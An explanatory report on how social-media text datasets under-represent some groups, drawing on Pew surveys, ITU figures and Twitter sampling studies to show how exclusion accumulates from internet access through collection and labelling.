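# Demographic bias in social-media language datasets: who is left out, how it happens and what has been tried

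## What it means for a language dataset to leave people out

Demographic bias in a language dataset is a systematic difference between the people who wrote its text and the people its users take it to represent. A collection of tweets may hold the words of millions of people and still contain little or nothing by people over seventy, residents of poor rural districts, or people who read Twitter every day but never posted. Software trained on such a collection may work less well for those people. Most research on the problem comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds software to handle human language, such as search engines, machine translation, hate-speech detectors and chatbots.

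Most of this software learns from examples. Developers gather a body of text, the training set, and adjust the program until its outputs on that text are mostly right. For a hate-speech detector, the examples are posts that people have already marked as hateful or harmless. The developers then measure the program on a test set, a second body of text that it has not processed. They often split one collection into the two sets, so a group missing from the collection is missing from both, and the test score does not show how well the program handles that group's language. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word from a far bigger body of text, the pretraining corpus.

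For decades, the text in language datasets came from newspapers and books. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, describe standard datasets built from 1980s and 1990s articles in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, typically written by white, middle-aged, educated, upper-middle-class men. Researchers who turned to social media were, if anything, including a wider range of writers. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, also mention lower costs and larger samples than surveys offer, as fewer people agree to answer surveys. Posts also record reactions to events such as floods and elections as they happen, and show how people behave without anyone having to ask them.

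The change brought researchers closer to the people they study. Hovy and Spruit (2016) observed in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* that someone who writes a tweet is a living person whom the results can affect, whereas the author of a novel or an old news story is somewhat distant from the research. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count the people whose web text fills pretraining corpora among the workers on whom language models depend, and note that many contribute without consenting or even knowing.

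### From a population to a dataset

In survey research, a sampling frame is the set of people or posts from which a sample could be drawn, so anyone outside it has no chance of selection. A sample is representative if its make-up matches that of a stated population, and selection bias is any systematic departure from that match. Sen and colleagues adapted the standard catalogue of survey errors to "digital traces", meaning posts, likes, follows and other records of online behaviour. Their running example is a researcher who estimates a US president's approval from tweets and has a population in mind, such as American voters. The builder of a general-purpose training set often has no such population in mind, and nobody can judge whether the dataset is representative until someone specifies one.

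The first people left out are those who are not online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, which leaves 2 billion with hardly any way into a dataset of online text. Income makes the largest difference, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. The gap between city and countryside is smaller (82% against 63%), and the gap between men and women is smaller again (79% against 74%). Young people are more likely to be online than other age groups. Internet use also varies among people who are online, as the average mobile broadband subscription in a high-income country carries about six times as much data as one in a low-income country.

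People who are online may not use the platform that a researcher studies. Sen and colleagues use the term platform coverage error for the mismatch between a platform's users and the population being studied. Their example is Reddit, where users in a 2013 survey were predominantly young, white and male. The mismatch changes as people join and leave the platform. Some accounts also represent businesses or are run by automated programs, so they do not correspond to individual people.

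Someone who joins a platform but expects a hostile reception may read without posting, and a researcher who sees only posts cannot distinguish that person from someone who never joined. At this step the unit of counting also changes from people to posts, so a user who writes a hundred posts a week has a hundred times as many chances of entering the dataset as someone who writes one.

Researchers usually collect posts by searching for keywords, hashtags, places or particular accounts. A keyword list that reflects how adult Americans talk about politics will tend to miss teenagers and Spanish speakers in the United States, who use other words for the same things. If a search for "Trump" also returns posts about playing a trump card, a researcher can delete them afterwards. But recovering posts that the search missed, such as those that call the president by a nickname, requires a new collection.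 Searching by place excludes people who do not state where they live, and some groups state it less often than others.

After collecting text, researchers remove spam, unwanted languages and writing they judge to be poor. The Gradient's *New Technology, Old Problems* cites a warning from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues that discarding text with potentially offensive words may remove the writing of LGBTQ people along with the abuse. Ziems and colleagues point out that rules for quality also reflect the values of the developers who wrote them. Developers who use software to identify and keep only English text can also discard some African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. *Language (Technology) is Power*, a 2020 paper by Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, lists language identification among the tools that work less well on text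 with features of AAE.

Labelling, the last step, leaves people out in a different way, because their text stays in the dataset but other people, called annotators, judge it. Hovy and Prabhumoye cite a 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which found that annotators mistook harmless banter for hate speech when they did not know the speakers' conventions. Annotators may not have much say either, since Ziems and colleagues note that a project manager or a paying client often decides which values the labels should express.

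Small losses multiply along this chain. As a hypothetical example, suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a member of B is 80% as likely as a member of A to get through each of the five steps before labelling. After all five, a member of B is only about 33% as likely to remain (0.8 to the fifth power), and B's share of the dataset has fallen from half to about a quarter. An audit of any one step would find only a moderate difference.

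### Why missing authors matter to software

An unbalanced dataset can do harm because people don't all write alike. If they did, a program could learn from Californians' writing and still work well for Kenyans. The field's best-known argument that unbalanced datasets can do harm comes from Hovy and Spruit's paper.

People's age, origin and social position affect how they write, so "any data set carries a demographic bias", whether or not anyone recorded who the authors were. "Bias" is close to neutral here and means that the text contains information about a particular set of people. It becomes a problem because standard learning methods assume that texts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every text, including those the finished program will process, is a separate draw from the same distribution. When the program is used on text by a different set of authors,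 this assumption fails and accuracy falls.

Hovy and Prabhumoye give the example "That was a sick performance!", which is praise from a teenager but disgust from an octogenarian. A program trained on text by octogenarians learns their meaning of "sick" correctly, but then applies it to teenagers too. Mixing text from both groups only partly solves the problem. Training usually tries to minimize average error over the whole training set, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the text. If teenagers wrote 5% of the examples, and nothing else in the text indicates who is writing, the program gets the lowest average error by reading "sick" as octogenarians do. More text by teenagers helps a program learn words that were rare in its training data, but when two groups use the same word in opposite senses, the program also needs information about which group is writing.

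Hovy and Spruit's position paper reports no experiment of its own on this point. It relies on two 2015 studies that found lower accuracy for young people and ethnic minorities, and it suggests simple remedies, such as downsampling the over-represented group. Its main lasting contribution is its vocabulary. Exclusion is a side effect of data, in which the training set lacks some people and the program then performs worse for them or fails. Overgeneralisation is a side effect of modelling. Their example is software that guesses users' traits from what they write, where the harm comes from false positives. An email that congratulates someone on retiring at thirty is funny, but the same error rate is serious in a program that guesses religion or sexual orientation. They advise developers to ask whether a false answer would be worse than no answer. Later writers use "overgeneralisation" more broadly,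 and from here on this report uses it in that wider sense, to mean applying what was true of one group's text to people whom the sample did not cover.

### The precedent in psychology

Hovy and Spruit took their analogy from psychology, which had faced a similar complaint. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, coined the term WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the samples came from countries with 12% of the world's population. Many of the subjects were students taking psychology courses. They estimated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

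Henrich and colleagues describe two cases in which it is safe to generalise from a narrow sample. In the first, good evidence shows that people vary little in the trait under study. In the second, the sample sits near the middle of the human range, so conclusions drawn from it are at least roughly right for most people. Their review found that WEIRD subjects often meet neither condition. Even a visual illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal varied in strength across 16 societies, and WEIRD subjects were frequently at the extreme across many kinds of experiment. Henrich and colleagues do not deny that people share a great deal, but they argue that psychologists could not tell which traits were shared and which were local while they studied only one kind of person.

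Both conditions look doubtful for language. People vary in how they write. English has the most data and tools, but Hovy and Spruit describe its word forms and syntax as global outliers.

Social-media research turns out to be less Western than the analogy would suggest. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *WEIRD ICWSM*, examined 420 papers from the International Conference on Web and Social Media, published between 2018 and 2022, and found that 37% used only Western data. The figures they give for two other computing conferences are 76% for CHI, on human-computer interaction, and 84% for FAccT, on fairness and accountability. The comparison is a useful check on the idea that online data is always the narrowest kind, though it has weak spots. Where a paper did not say which countries its users came from, Septiandri and colleagues filled in the platform's usage rates by country,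 and they report that the results look more Western without that step. They also found that the ICWSM papers drew on richer and more educated countries than the FAccT papers did. And a count of countries cannot show who within a country was posting. (The study has a small irony of its own. It recruited the crowdworkers who extracted its data from six English-speaking countries, which is understandable, since they had to read papers in English.)

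### How an average conceals a gap

Unequal performance can go unnoticed for a long time, because developers commonly report one score for the whole test set. Take an invented test set in which group A wrote 95% of the texts and group B wrote 5%. The program is right on 94% of A's texts and 70% of B's. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 70% = 92.8%.

Suppose 95% of the texts in a test set come from group A and 5% from group B, and a program classifies 94% of A's texts correctly but only 70% of B's. Its overall accuracy is 92.8%, only 1.2 points below its accuracy for A alone, yet its error rate is five times as high for B as for A (30% against 6%). If it got every one of B's texts wrong, it would still score 89.3%. Worse, if a developer finds a change that raises A's accuracy by half a point and lowers B's by five points, the overall score rises to 93.0%, and anyone choosing by that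 score will adopt the change.

The obvious solution is to report accuracy separately for each group, but this requires knowing who wrote each text and having enough text from each group. If the test set has 1,000 texts, only 50 are from group B. An accuracy of 70% on 50 texts has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so B's true accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The shortage of text from B, which may have caused the problem, also makes it hard to measure. Users have trouble noticing it too. Hovy and Prabhumoye remark that users can see when a system fails outright and object, but can detect somewhat worse output only by comparing it with what other people get.

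### Three claims in one word

A gap in accuracy is not in itself a harm. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on "bias" in NLP and criticised many of them for never explaining what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. Thirty of the papers cited the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues call on researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

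Some studies of African American English (AAE) found that software for analyzing grammar makes more errors on text with features of AAE, but they did not say whom those errors harm. Others found that toxicity detectors, which score posts for offensiveness, rate such text as more offensive. These studies also explained how speakers could be harmed, since platforms may delete their posts more often and they may have to change how they write to stay online. Blodgett and colleagues thought that even these studies said too little about the long history of treating AAE as bad English.

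The word "exclusion" combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a group's text is scarce in a dataset, that a program built on the dataset works worse for that group, and that the scarcity causes the worse performance. Counting authors can establish the first, and testing the program on each group's text can establish the second. Neither method establishes the cause. Scarcity also does not guarantee worse performance, since an underrepresented group may write much as the majority does.

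Hovy and Prabhumoye's own scheme includes possible causes other than scarcity. They name five sources of bias: the choice of data, the labels, the numerical representations of words that programs take as input, the models themselves, and the design of the research. If outsiders mislabel a group's posts, for instance, adding more posts labelled the same way would repeat the mistake. Hovy and Prabhumoye also assert that even balanced, well-labelled datasets contain bias, which would seem to count against scarcity as the explanation, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They cite word representations that link "woman" with "homemaker", and by their own account that link came from the text used to train the representations. A small balanced dataset can therefore inherit the bias of a large unbalanced one. The example also concerns what texts say about women, not how many women wrote them.

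Scarcity and poor performance can also share a cause. Blodgett and colleagues repeat sociologist Ruha Benjamin's account of an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Australian, Singaporean and Indian English and asked about African American English. The boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market". This is a single secondhand anecdote, but if such decisions are common, a company will collect little data from a group and also put little effort into testing and fixing its product for them. A comparison of finished products would then find worse service for groups with little data, even if the missing text explained only part of the difference. To find out how much it explains, researchers have to change a group's share of the training text while holding the labels, model and test set fixed.

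## Surveys of who uses and posts on each platform

Researchers can find out who uses a platform by surveying a random sample of the public, or by taking a set of the platform's accounts and guessing the owners' demographics. A survey costs more, but respondents state their own age and race, and the sample includes people who never joined. The US-based Pew Research Center has run such surveys for more than a decade.

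*Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 US adults, conducted between February and June 2025. YouTube (84%) and Facebook (71%) had the most users. Half of adults used Instagram, 37% TikTok, 32% WhatsApp, 26% Reddit, 25% Snapchat and 21% X. A new collection of posts from X would therefore leave out roughly four in five American adults. Pew surveyed 5,511 adults for a newer edition, *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), published in October, and again found that YouTube and Facebook had the most users. The figures below come from the 2025 edition, which Pew paired with a second survey on how often people visit four of the platforms.

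The main survey sampled from the US Postal Service's list of home addresses. Pew's contractor drew 18,800 of them at random, took extra addresses from mainly Black and mainly Hispanic neighbourhoods, and mailed each household a letter with two dollar bills visible through the envelope. People could reply online, on paper or by phone, and 2,349 replied online and 2,331 on paper. A web-only poll would miss the 4% of adults who don't use the internet.

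About 29% of households replied. Pew then weighted the answers so that the sample matched census figures on age, race, education and other traits. This weighting cannot correct for differences between people who reply and otherwise similar people who don't. If those who reply spend more or less time on social media, every figure here is somewhat off. The same problem is bigger in the second survey, which went to a panel of people who had agreed to take surveys regularly. Of those invited, 89% answered, but the response rate is 3% once Pew counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out.

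### Each platform leaves out different people

The table lists the share of each group that visits a platform at least once a day, as Gottfried and Park report it.

| US adults, early 2025 | X | TikTok | YouTube | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 24% | 48% | 52% |
| Men | 15% | 19% | 58% | 44% |
| Women | 6% | 28% | 39% | 60% |
| White | 9% | 19% | 41% | 54% |
| Black | 13% | 31% | 56% | 44% |
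| Hispanic | 12% | 38% | 61% | 55% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 10% | 17% | 70% | 48% |
| Aged 18–29 | 18% | 47% | 66% | 49% |
| Aged 30–49 | 10% | 28% | 54% | 58% |
| Aged 50–64 | 9% | 17% | 45% | 54% |
| Aged 65 and over | 4% | 5% | 27% | 45% |
| Lower income | 10% | 31% | 53% | 58% |
| Upper income | 11% | 14% | 43% | 45% |
| High school or less | 9% | 29% | 48% | 56% |
| College degree | 11% | 16% | 47% | 47% |
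| Urban | 10% | 28% | 55% | 49% |
| Rural | 8% | 25% | 42% | 57% |

Social media tends to over-represent the young, but the common claim that it also over-represents the rich and the educated does not hold up well. Poorer and less educated Americans are more likely than others to visit Facebook and TikTok every day. On X, income and education make almost no difference, while men are two and a half times as likely as women to visit daily. Reddit does over-represent the educated, as about 40% of college graduates ever use it, against 15% of people with a high school diploma or less. It also leans male and young.

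A researcher concerned about the gender balance of X could add posts from Facebook, which women visit more often than men. Combining platforms doesn't correct for age in the same way, because people 65 and over use all four at below-average rates. The age gap is wider on Instagram than on Facebook or YouTube, with 80% of adults under 30 using Instagram compared with 19% of those 65 and over. Facebook comes closest to including older people, since 45% of them visit it daily.

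These percentages need converting before they describe a dataset. Pew reports how likely a man is to use X, whereas someone who collects posts from X needs to know how many of its users are men. The conversion is

group's share of users = group's share of the population × group's rate of use ÷ overall rate of use.

If there are equal numbers of men and women, men make up about 71% (15 ÷ (15 + 6)) of the Americans who visit X daily.

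The make-up of a platform's users can also change while its name and software stay much the same. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X (counting independents who lean towards either party). In 2025, 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did. If the two groups were equal in size, the Republican share of these users would have risen from 43% to 56%. A hate-speech detector trained on X posts from 2023 and tested on X posts from 2025 would be tested on a noticeably different set of American authors. Comparisons over longer periods are riskier, because Pew interviewed people by phone until 2021 and then moved to web and paper questionnaires. Some of the growth in Reddit use since 2021, from 18% to 26%, may come from the new method.

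### Guessing from names and places

The other approach is to study the accounts themselves, which can cover millions of people. *Understanding the Demographics of Twitter Users* (Mislove, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) began with 1.76 billion tweets that 55 million users sent between March 2006 and August 2009. This was possible because more than 91% of Twitter users left their profiles and posts public, which also helps explain why so much research relies on a platform that most Americans don't use.

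Twitter did not ask users for their gender or race, so Mislove and colleagues used the names and locations that people typed into their profiles. Three quarters of the public accounts listed a location. The researchers looked these entries up in Google Maps, starting with the most common, and kept the ones inside the United States that were more precise than a state. This left 3.3 million users, equal to 1.15% of the U.S. population in the 2000 census, and the researchers sorted them by county.

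Twitter users were heavily urban. In the median county, users whose location was known amounted to 0.324% of residents. Among counties with more than 100,000 people, 93.5% exceeded that rate, compared with 40.8% of smaller counties. The typical rate was about ten times as high in counties of a million people as in counties of a thousand. Much of the Midwest had few users for its population, although Chicago had many.

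Some of this gap may come from the way Mislove and colleagues looked up locations. Thousands of people might type "Chicago" into their profiles, but very few will type the name of any one village, so a search that starts with the most common entries and stops early will miss villagers. Mislove and colleagues don't report how many entries they left out. Of the users who listed a location, they placed only 8.8% in the United States, which had more Twitter users than any other country at the time. This suggests that they left a lot of entries unplaced, but it is hard to tell how much of the tenfold difference that explains.

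To infer gender, they compared users' first names with the 1,000 most popular names for American boys and girls in each year from 1900 to 2009. They dropped names, such as Avery, that did not belong to one sex at least 95% of the time. The remaining 5,836 names matched 64.2% of the users, and 71.8% of the matches were male. The male majority was larger among the earliest people to join and shrank over time.

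More than a third of users had no match, and they may well differ from the rest. Women might be more reluctant to give their real names, for instance, and a list of babies born in the United States will miss many immigrants. Even so, the finding of a male majority is fairly safe. The matched men alone make up 46% of all users (0.642 × 0.718), so for men to be only half of the total, about 89% of the unmatched users would have to be women. That calculation assumes the matched names are accurate, and Mislove and colleagues acknowledge that people can misstate them.

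### Why the race estimates are weaker

Race was much harder to estimate. Mislove and colleagues used Census Bureau data that give, for each surname shared by more than 100 Americans, the proportion of people in each racial or ethnic group. Of people called Myers in 2000, 86% were white, 9.7% Black, 1.4% Hispanic and 0.4% Asian, so each Twitter user called Myers counted as 0.86 of a white user, 0.097 of a Black user and so on. The researchers added up these fractions for all users in each county and compared the totals with the county's census figures. Hispanic users were underrepresented in the Southwest, Black users were underrepresented in the South and Midwest, and white users were overrepresented in many large cities.

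Surnames are poor evidence of the racial makeup of Twitter's users. Only 18.5% of the users had a surname that pointed to one group with more than 95% reliability, so the researchers did not attempt a national total. The method also assumes that people with the same surname are equally likely to join whatever their race, which is close to assuming what it is meant to measure. If Black Americans called Myers joined Twitter at twice the rate of everyone else with the name, they would be about 18% of the users called Myers, but the method would still count 9.7%.

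The county comparisons are also flawed because they use national surname proportions. In a Southern county where half the residents are Black, perhaps half of the people called Myers are Black too. Even if Twitter users there were a perfect cross-section of the county, the method would count only 9.7% of users called Myers as Black, so Black users would appear underrepresented. In a city with a smaller share of white residents than the country as a whole, white users would tend to appear overrepresented. Mislove and colleagues reported both patterns. Their result could still be true, but the same maps could have appeared if race had no effect on who joined.

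### Groups that join and still go missing

Surveys that ask people their race give a clearer answer, at least for recent years. In Pew's 2025 data, 62% of Hispanic and 54% of Black adults used Instagram, compared with 45% of white adults. Both groups were also much more likely than white adults to visit YouTube and TikTok daily. On X the differences were only three or four points, about the size of the sampling error, with no sign that Black or Hispanic adults were underrepresented. However, Black adults were less likely than white adults to visit Facebook daily (44% compared with 54%).

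A group can be scarce in a dataset even when many of its members use the platform. If a collection of posts from X contains less text by Black Americans than their share of the population would predict, low use of the platform is unlikely to be the reason. The shortfall probably arose later, when people decided whether to post, when a researcher chose search terms, or when software discarded posts it did not recognise as English.

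A group can also be over-represented and still be a small part of the data. For example, if a group makes up 12% of adults and 13% of its members visit X daily, compared with 10% of all adults, the formula above gives it about 16% of daily visitors. If all daily visitors post equally often, everyone else still writes about 84% of the text that a program learns from.

Pew's samples are too small to break down the smaller groups any further. The main survey included 512 Black adults, with a margin of error of 6 points, and 211 Asian adults, with a margin of almost 9 points. If a fifth of the Black respondents used X, that would be about 100 people, of whom one or two might be over 65 and live in rural areas. Pew also interviewed people only in English and Spanish, and its results for Asian Americans cover only English speakers. This is a minor limitation for most polling questions, but it excludes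 some of the people most relevant to a study of whose language is missing.

### From users to posts

Pew asked people whether they "ever use" a platform and how often they visit it, but the answers don't show who posts and who only reads or watches.

How often people visit a platform is a slightly better guide to what a dataset contains than whether they use it at all. Pew adjusted its panel to match the main survey's totals for Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, so comparing the two surveys is reasonable. In the US, 71% of adults use Facebook and 52% visit it daily, or about three quarters of its users. For X, the figures are 21% and 10%, so only about half of its users visit daily. People who visit less often have fewer chances to post, but even daily visitors can differ enormously in how much they write.

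An average doesn't show how unevenly people post. The tweets in the collection that Mislove and colleagues used average 32 per user over three and a half years, which could mean that everyone wrote 32 tweets or that a few people wrote nearly all of them. The difference matters when the heavy posters are unlike other users. On a hypothetical platform with 500 men and 500 women, 100 people might write 8,000 of the week's 10,000 posts and the other 900 the remaining 2,000. If 70 of the 100 heavy posters are men, and the other users all post equally often, men write about 66% of the posts. A survey would correctly find that half the users are women, but a researcher who relied on it would overestimate women's share of the posts.

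Mislove and colleagues' estimates have the same limitation because they counted each user once, regardless of how much that user wrote. To measure who writes the posts, researchers need survey respondents to share their account names, so that each person's number of posts can be linked to their own answers about age, gender and race. Without that link, a demographically balanced set of users is weak evidence that the texts are balanced too.

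### Outside the United States

In the United States, 96% of adults use the internet, so most of the selection happens when people choose platforms and decide whether to post. In much of the world it happens earlier, because many people are not online. ITU's worldwide figures for 2026, given in the previous section, average over large regional differences. Life.ru's *Четверть человечества до сих пор живёт без интернета* (2026), a Russian news item relaying a *Daily Mail* story about the ITU report, puts the share of people online at 42% in Africa and between 87% and 93% in Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gives 2025 figures of 77% for Asia-Pacific and 70% for the Arab States.

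Some groups within these regions are much less likely to be online than the averages suggest. According to ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025), city dwellers in Africa were 2.6 times as likely to be online as people in the countryside, compared with 1.1 times in Europe. ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) divides the percentage of women online by the percentage of men, and treats anything from 0.98 to 1.02 as parity. Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet group had reached parity. Asia-Pacific scored 0.91, the Arab States scored 0.86, and Africa scored lower than both. If the Arab States have equal numbers of men and women, a score of 0.86 means that roughly 75% of men and 65% of women were online.

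Lack of a phone and the price of data are bigger obstacles to getting online than lack of a signal, since 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. ITU estimates that 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a phone. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of national income per head, about five times the worldwide median. Worldwide, 86% of people aged 15 to 24 are online, compared with 74% of everyone else.

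ITU revises its earlier estimates whenever it publishes new ones, so a difference between two editions may not reflect a real change in internet use. Its estimate of internet use in low-income countries was 23% in the 2025 edition and 32% in the 2026 edition. Between the same editions, the estimate for city dwellers worldwide fell from 85% to 82%, although total internet use rose. That fall is more likely to come from revised estimates than from a real decline in urban use. Revisions may also explain Africa's apparent rise from 36% to 42%.

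Even with the higher figure, if every internet user in Africa joined one platform, it would reach a smaller share of the continent's people than Facebook reaches of American adults. ITU's figures give only this upper limit, because they cover access, prices, skills and phone ownership, but not which platforms people use or which languages they write in. A researcher who wants to know how many of Nigeria's X users are rural women would need a national survey as detailed as Pew's. Without one, the researcher would again have to guess from profiles, and a list of popular American baby names would be of little use for Nigerian users.

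## Comparisons of ways to collect posts

Researchers who collect posts from the same platform in the same month can end up with text by quite different people, depending on whether they take every hundredth post, search for a hashtag or keep only posts with a location attached. The platform's users are the same each time, so any difference too large to be chance comes from the method of collection. Comparing these datasets can't show anything about people who never joined or never posted. Almost all such comparisons concern Twitter, which gave researchers free access to its data until 2023.

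### A nearly complete day

The best way to judge a sample of posts is to compare it with the full set it came from. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) collected almost every public tweet from the 24 hours before 15:00 UTC on 21 September 2022. Twitter's search interface for academics did not accept a request for all tweets, but it did accept requests for tweets in a given language that lacked a given word. The researchers therefore requested tweets in any of Twitter's 74 language codes that did not contain a long string of random characters. They split the day into 86,400 one-second searches and ran each one exactly ten minutes after the second it covered, so that every user had the same amount of time to delete a tweet.

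The searches returned 374,937,971 posts from 40,199,195 accounts. Half the posts were retweets, which repeat someone else's words, and about a fifth were not retweets, quotes or replies. 0.5% had a geotag, the coordinates or place name that a user can attach to a post.

This dataset is the nearest thing to a complete sampling frame that researchers have had for Twitter, and others later drew a hate-speech test set called HateDay from it. But it covers only one day, so it represents Twitter's users much less completely than that day's posts. Someone who tweets every day is certain to be in it, while someone who tweets on one day a month has about a 1 in 30 chance. News also affects what people write on any single day. In this dataset, hashtags about the protests in Iran after the death of Mahsa Amini accounted for 16.6% of all uses of the 500 most common hashtags. Nearly 20% of the accounts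 showed signs of automation, according to bot-detection software.

### The free 1% stream

Before 2023, most researchers relied on two free Twitter streams. The sample stream delivered about 1% of all tweets, regardless of topic. The filtered stream delivered tweets that matched a researcher's keywords, places or accounts, up to 1% of all Twitter traffic at that moment. When a topic was popular enough to exceed that limit, the researcher received only some of the matching tweets, and Twitter did not explain how it chose them.

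In *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013) compared the free filtered stream with the "Firehose", an expensive feed of all public tweets. From 14 December 2011 to 10 January 2012 they sent both the same request, for tweets about the conflict in Syria. The Firehose returned 1,280,344 tweets and the free stream 528,592, or 41%. Because of the cap, the free stream's share fell on the days when people tweeted most about Syria. A researcher using it to study a crisis would therefore lose the most text when the crisis was at its height.

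The tweets missing from the free stream were not a random selection. Morstatter and colleagues drew 100 random samples from the Firehose, each the same size as the free stream's sample. The ten most common hashtags were in nearly the correct order in these random samples, but were sometimes closer to reverse order in the free stream. The free stream also reflected the topics of discussion less accurately than the random samples on four of the five days tested.

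Morstatter and colleagues did not compare Twitter users' age, gender or race, but they counted geotagged tweets by continent. Outside the area around Syria that they had requested, the free stream returned 293 of 607 tweets from North America (48%) and 33 of 156 from Africa (21%). Asia's share was also lower in the free stream than in the full set of tweets (30% against 34%). They describe the two distributions as similar, which is fair for most continents, but a tweet from Africa was less than half as likely to be returned as one from North America. The counts are small, and a few busy accounts could have produced much of the gap.

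The sample stream looks more representative than the filtered stream. In *When is it Biased?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014) compared the sample stream with the Firehose for tweets containing "syria" over four hours in August 2013, and found that the sample stream's hashtag ranking closely resembled that of a random sample. However, the sample stream returns fewer tweets on a given topic. If a topic makes up 10% of Twitter, the filtered stream can return tweets equal to 1% of all traffic, but the sample stream returns only a tenth as many.

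Alizadeh, Zare and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users*, recount a 2018 finding that Twitter's sample stream consisted of tweets that reached its servers between milliseconds 657 and 666 of any second, a window covering 1% of each second. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, found a related pattern in a filtered stream of tweets about cyberbullying, which kept every tweet sent at millisecond 657 but only 6% of those sent at millisecond 550. People can't time a tweet to the millisecond by hand, so for them this selection is close to random. An automated account can, however, and so get far more of its posts into researchers' samples.

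Even a random sample of posts over-represents people who post a lot. In *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations*, Yang, Hui and Menczer (2022) used 143 hashtags about the 2018 US midterm elections to collect about 60 million tweets by 3.5 million accounts. From these, they drew 8,092 accounts by picking tweets at random and another 8,092 by picking accounts at random. More than 65% of the accounts in the first group had written over 100 of the collected tweets, compared with 12% or less in the second.

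Researchers can give every account the same chance of selection by listing the accounts and drawing from the list at random. This may still give some people a higher chance of selection than others. Patone and Zhang (2019), in *On two existing approaches to statistical analysis of social media data*, point out that one person may run several accounts and that outsiders cannot see which accounts share an owner.

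### Keywords and hashtags

Researchers usually build a dataset about a topic by searching for keywords. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues, 2022) found that Twitter's interface for academics returned almost every available tweet for a given keyword and period. The remaining bias came from the choice of keywords. People in a debate don't always use its hashtags, as *The Twitter parliamentarian database* notes, and some people who use the hashtags aren't taking part in it.

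The choice of search terms also affects whose posts are collected. In *Whom Should We Sense in "Social Sensing"*, An and Weber (2015) searched a 10% sample of 2014's tweets for the word "flu" and, separately, for phrases about losing a job, such as "got fired". They used software to keep only tweets that reported an actual illness or job loss. They could infer gender from first names for only about a third of the users. Among these, women made up 62% of those writing about flu and 49% of those writing about unemployment. The platform, period and cleaning rules were the same, so the topic is the most likely reason for the difference.

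The problem is worse when researchers are looking for something rare, such as abuse. Suppose one post in 200 is abusive. If a team pays annotators to label 10,000 random posts, it gets about 50 abusive examples, which is too few to train a detector. If the team instead labels 10,000 posts found by searching for a list of slurs, and one in five is abusive, it gets 2,000 examples for the same money, which is why teams choose the search.

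Collecting abusive posts by keyword narrows the topics, since abuse that uses none of the listed words is left out. A list of slurs, like any keyword list, also tends to miss words used by people unlike its compilers. If the list includes the name of a television show whose fans are fighting, a detector trained on the posts may learn to treat any mention of the show as a sign of abuse.

Keyword search also narrows the range of people whose posts are collected. A few angry accounts can write much of the abuse in a quarrel, so 2,000 abusive posts may come from far fewer than 2,000 people. If the team then splits the posts at random into training and test sets, the same accounts appear in both, and the detector can score well by recognising their habits. The search also overrepresents people who use a slur in a friendly way within their own group, because it finds their posts every time they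 do. Outsiders may then label those posts as hateful, as in the labelling experiment described earlier, and the detector will learn to penalise the group it was meant to protect.

### Geotagged posts only

Researchers who want posts from a particular place often keep only those with a geotag, because it is precise and needs no guesswork. Malik, Lamba and colleagues (2015), in *Population Bias in Geotagged Tweets*, tested whether the people who use geotags are a random selection of Americans. They collected 144,877,685 geotagged tweets that 2,612,876 accounts sent from the 48 adjoining US states and Washington DC between April and July 2013. They assigned each account to the block group from which it tweeted most often. Block groups are the smallest areas for which the US Census Bureau publishes data, and there are about 216,000 of them.

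If geotaggers were a random selection, a block group with twice as many residents should have about twice as many geotaggers. In the regression that Malik and colleagues used,

log(users) = a + b × log(population),

the slope *b* should then be about 1. They checked the method on the number of men in each block group, which does follow population, and got a slope of 0.999. For geotaggers it was 0.49, which means that doubling the population increased the number of geotaggers by only about 40%. Population explained 11% of the variation between block groups.

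They then added other census figures to see what did predict geotagging. Among the age groups, the number of residents aged 18 to 29 was the strongest predictor. Its coefficient was 0.39, so 1% more young adults was associated with about 0.39% more geotaggers. The paper's figure of 39% is a misreading of the coefficient, because the model uses logarithms. Block groups with more Asian, Black or Hispanic residents, higher incomes or a coastal location also had more geotaggers, and those with more rural residents had fewer.

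These results describe places, so they are weaker evidence about individuals. A neighbourhood with many young adults may have more geotaggers because young adults use geotags, or because visitors of all ages use them in its bars. Visitors clearly matter, since the block groups where the most people sent geotagged tweets included the Las Vegas Strip, Disneyland and several airports. Many people also tweet more from work than from home, which would pull the slope below 1 even if every resident were equally likely to use geotags. The study can't separate the decision to use geotags from the earlier decision to join Twitter.

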